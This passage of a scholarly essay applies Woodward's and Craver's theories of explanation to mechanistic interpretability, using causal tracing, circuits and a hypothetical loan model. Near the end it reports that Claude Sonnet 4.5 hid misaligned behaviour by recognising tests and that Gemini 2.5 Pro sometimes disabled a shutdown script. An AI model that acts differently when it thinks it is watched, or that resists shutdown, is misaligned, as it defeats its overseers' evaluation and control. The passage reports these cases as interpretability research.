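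Woodward's account gives internal states no special status. Occluding part of an input also shows what the output would have been if something had been different, so under this account it provides an explanation. If claims about internal states form a separate category, it is because of the variables they concern.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Craver developed his account in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) to describe what neuroscientists look for. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some behaviour, and the scientist has to find out which parts belong to it. Under Craver's original test, mutual manipulability, a part belongs if changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

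Critics objected to the second half of this test. A cause must be distinct from its effect, but a part's activity is included in the behaviour of the whole. When a roundworm backs away from a touch on its head, the firing of its touch neurons is one stage of backing away, so neither can cause the other. The critics argued that nobody can intervene on the whole behaviour without directly changing some of its parts, which breaks Woodward's rule about bypassing routes. The same is true of a network such as GPT-2 XL. The computation in its middle layers is part of its answering "Seattle", so a researcher who changes the answering also changes the computation.

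Craver and colleagues responded by describing the behaviour as a process that begins with the touch and ends with the backward movement. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. Each experiment then tests an ordinary causal claim about separate events. They note that this amounts to causal mediation, the framework that Vig and colleagues applied to GPT-2. On this view, an attention head carries some of the input's effect to the output, so it is loose to say that the head causes the network's behaviour.

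The revised test has four conditions, which together are enough to show that a part belongs.

| Condition | In the worm | In causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the part changes the output | with the neuron disabled, a touch no longer makes the worm reverse | missing from the main experiment, which restores clean states but doesn't corrupt them in a clean run |
| Stimulating the part produces the output | current in the neuron makes the worm reverse | restoring the state makes the correct answer more likely |
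| The part responds when the input produces the output | the neuron fires after a touch | the state differs between the clean and corrupted runs |
| The values in these experiments match | the artificial firing resembles the firing after a touch | the restored value is the one from the clean run |

The finding therefore has a different gap under Craver's account than under Woodward's. Craver's account requires a patch in the opposite direction, to test whether the model still answers correctly when only this state is corrupted.

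The last condition excludes cases where an experimenter drives a part far outside its usual range. For example, overstimulating the worm's neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head never does. Steering with a large vector may fail this condition. A patch satisfies it for the replaced state, because the new value comes from an actual run. The combination of that value with the rest of the network may still be unnatural.

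Even if a state met all four conditions, we would know only that it belongs to the mechanism, not how the parts together produce the answer. Craver and colleagues add that successful manipulation is evidence of a continuous process from input to output, but isn't what makes that process a mechanism. So a result that Woodward would count as a thin explanation is, for Craver, evidence about one part that an explanation would include.

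A definition from within the field is closer to Craver's view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out these terms to mean that an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make testable predictions. Meng and colleagues' result fails only the third requirement, because it identifies just one link in the chain. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) comes much closer to meeting that requirement.

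### Parts that the test misses, and parts it can't exclude

Craver and colleagues don't claim that their test finds every part. One kidney can regulate the concentration of a person's blood by itself, so removing the other may have no visible effect. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle between the pedals, and the bicycle won't go without it. Craver and colleagues count it as part of the drive train, even though pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it.

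The component that always outputs 5 is not a mediator, but later layers may depend on that 5 to work. If they do, the component resembles the bracket, and a full account of the mechanism would include it. Claims in any category limited to mediating states would then cover only part of what a mechanistic explanation must include.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, make two objections to the revised theory. The first is that it gives up the relation it set out to explain. Touching the worm changes the input, but its tendency to back away when touched stays the same. Changing that tendency would take something like rewiring its brain. The corresponding step in a language model is to edit the weights, which changes the answer to the same prompt. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the revised theory makes explaining a behaviour by its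 parts just another kind of causal explanation.

This objection is serious for anyone who thinks that parts explain wholes in a special, non-causal way. It does little to weaken claims about mediating states, which were already causal claims. But it removes one possible argument for giving them a separate category, which is that they rest on a relation other causal explanations lack.

Their second objection is that the revised test can't show that a part is irrelevant, because a part that fails one of the conditions may still be relevant. The test therefore gives no grounds for criticising an explanation that lists too many parts. Circuit researchers have the same problem with backup heads. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is one attempt to deal with it by removing other heads first, and the kidneys would pass a test of that kind.

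### How the parts work together

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that most explainability research can't explain how a trained system works as a whole, because it matches single methods to single contexts. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the error easy to explain and to predict for other labels.

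They want "holistic" explanations, which they distinguish from global ones. A partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average output changes with one feature, counts as global because it covers the whole model, but it doesn't reveal how the model is organised inside.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes three steps scientists take to reach such an explanation. Decomposition divides the system's task into smaller operations, or the system into parts. Localisation assigns each operation to the part that performs it. Recomposition, which Rabiza treats as optional, puts the parts back together in a working model. Causal tracing is mostly localisation, because it finds a site for recalling facts but doesn't divide recall into operations. The IOI study uses both decomposition and localisation. It splits the task into operations, such as detecting the repeated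 name, and assigns each one to particular heads.

Kästner and Crook illustrate all three steps with the same study that Rabiza uses, which examined the neurons that detect curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron, grouped similar neurons into families, and traced the connection weights back to the input. To test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to certain curved objects, they fed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the structure they had found, and it responded to images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

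Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt network as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. Similar responses alone would be weak evidence, since the two adders also respond identically. The evidence is stronger because the researchers had read the structure from the original weights before copying it.

As Kästner and Crook describe this example, none of its steps overwrites an activation. They explicitly say that mechanistic interpretability differs from other explainability research in how it coordinates its methods, not in the methods themselves. If they are right, a category defined by one experimental technique would exclude one of the best examples of a mechanistic explanation and include many isolated patches that explain little.

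They also reply to likely objections. One is that a model such as GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is too complex to explain. They answer that researchers need only find patterns, which may involve many parameters and recur throughout the network. Another is that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain by similar means. They reply that researchers know every weight in a network and can run any experiment on it. A third is that the work is too slow to keep up with new models, to which they reply that insights about one language model may carry over to others.

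Evidence published since then gives this hope mixed support at best. The site of factual recall differs between model families, and several explanations of a tiny network can pass the same tests. In December 2025, a leading team in the field wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. This evidence makes it less likely that anyone will soon have a holistic explanation of a large language model, though it doesn't refute Kästner and Crook's account of what such an explanation would be.

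### Three people ask about a refused loan

So far, the person who wants the explanation has been a scientist, but classical explainability often serves someone else, such as a person affected by a decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect a cause or two selected from many. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, so a good explanation has to fit what the listener already knows.

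Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications. It approves an application if the logit for "approve" is higher than the logit for "refuse". One applicant gets a difference of −0.4, so the bank refuses him. Three experiments give these results:

| Change | Logit difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.4 | refuse |
| monthly income raised from 2,400 to 2,700 euros | 0.1 | approve |
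| different place of birth | 0.4 | approve |
| original application, with one attention head's output taken from the run with the different birthplace | 0.2 | approve |

The income result is a standard counterfactual explanation. The applicant learns from it, in terms he understands, why the bank refused him rather than approving him, and what he might change. He can't change his birthplace, but the birthplace result may give him grounds for a complaint. Both results are true, but a bank that chooses which explanation to give has an obvious reason to prefer the income result.

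The finding about the patched head is contrastive too, since patching compares two runs. But the applicant has no use for its terms, because he doesn't know what an attention head is and can't alter one. Rabiza quotes Miller's definition of interpretability as the "degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". By that definition, patching can correctly identify a cause without making the decision more interpretable to the person it affects.

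An auditor who wants to know whether birthplace affects a bank model's decisions in general can change that field in a thousand applications. A result from one attention head and one applicant would add little. If the bank responds by deleting the field, the model might still infer birthplace from the applicant's school or languages, and the auditor could no longer change birthplace without changing those too. A researcher could look for an internal state that carries the inferred birthplace and swap it between applicants. This would test the effect of the inferred birthplace, which changing any single field can't isolate, but only if there were good evidence that the state carries birthplace and not, say, language.

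For the researcher, the counterfactuals describe the behaviour that needs explaining, and the patch is a first step towards explaining it. The full change of birthplace produces a rise of 0.8, of which the head accounts for 0.6. She would next ask which earlier components supply the head with information, and whether the head also does something legitimate, such as recognising foreign addresses.

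The applicant may benefit from her work without understanding it. Kästner and Crook point out that people often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it well. They also accept that the two approaches complement each other, and that the extra effort a mechanistic explanation requires may be justified only when the stakes are high.

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view that explanations have value only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 19% covered mechanistic interpretability and 18% covered feature attribution, but only 11% included a user study. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners,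 about 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project.

Moshkovitz and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at methods that claim to help such users, not at research on internals that seeks scientific understanding. By that standard, a patching study of GPT-2 needs no user study, but a company that offered the same patching result to an auditor as an explanation would have to show that it helped the auditor.

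### Judging interpretability by what it achieves

Some researchers now judge their own work on internals by whether it is useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda had co-written much of the practical advice on activation patching, so he knew the methods well. The team now starts from a goal related to the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress towards it, and tries the simplest methods first.

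One of the DeepMind team's examples comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

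Sorting research by usefulness gives different groups than sorting it by whether it makes causal claims about internal states. Subtracting the vector was useful, but a steering result alone doesn't show what the state carries in ordinary runs. The shutdown experiment was a causal test, but it changed only the input. Some of the best-supported claims about mediating states concern GPT-2 small, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* holds work on such small models to a higher standard because their quirks may not generalise. The team also says that its new approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that whether it counts as such doesn't matter.

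The pragmatic view leaves more room for causal claims than this suggests. When a project aims at understanding, the team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided the understanding serves the larger goal. An interchange intervention tests such a prediction. The team also concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should continue with it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, questions whether the two standards can coexist, because work judged by whether it beats simpler methods on a task will survive whether or not it produces understanding.

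Joshi and colleagues regard causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach because it can help specify when success on a proxy task should carry over to new conditions. If subtracting a vector reveals misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, someone still has to decide whether to trust the method in the next set, and knowing what information the affected states carry would help with that decision. In the loan case, the pragmatic approach would be for the auditor to change the birthplace field first, and to examine the model's internal states only if the bank has deleted that field.
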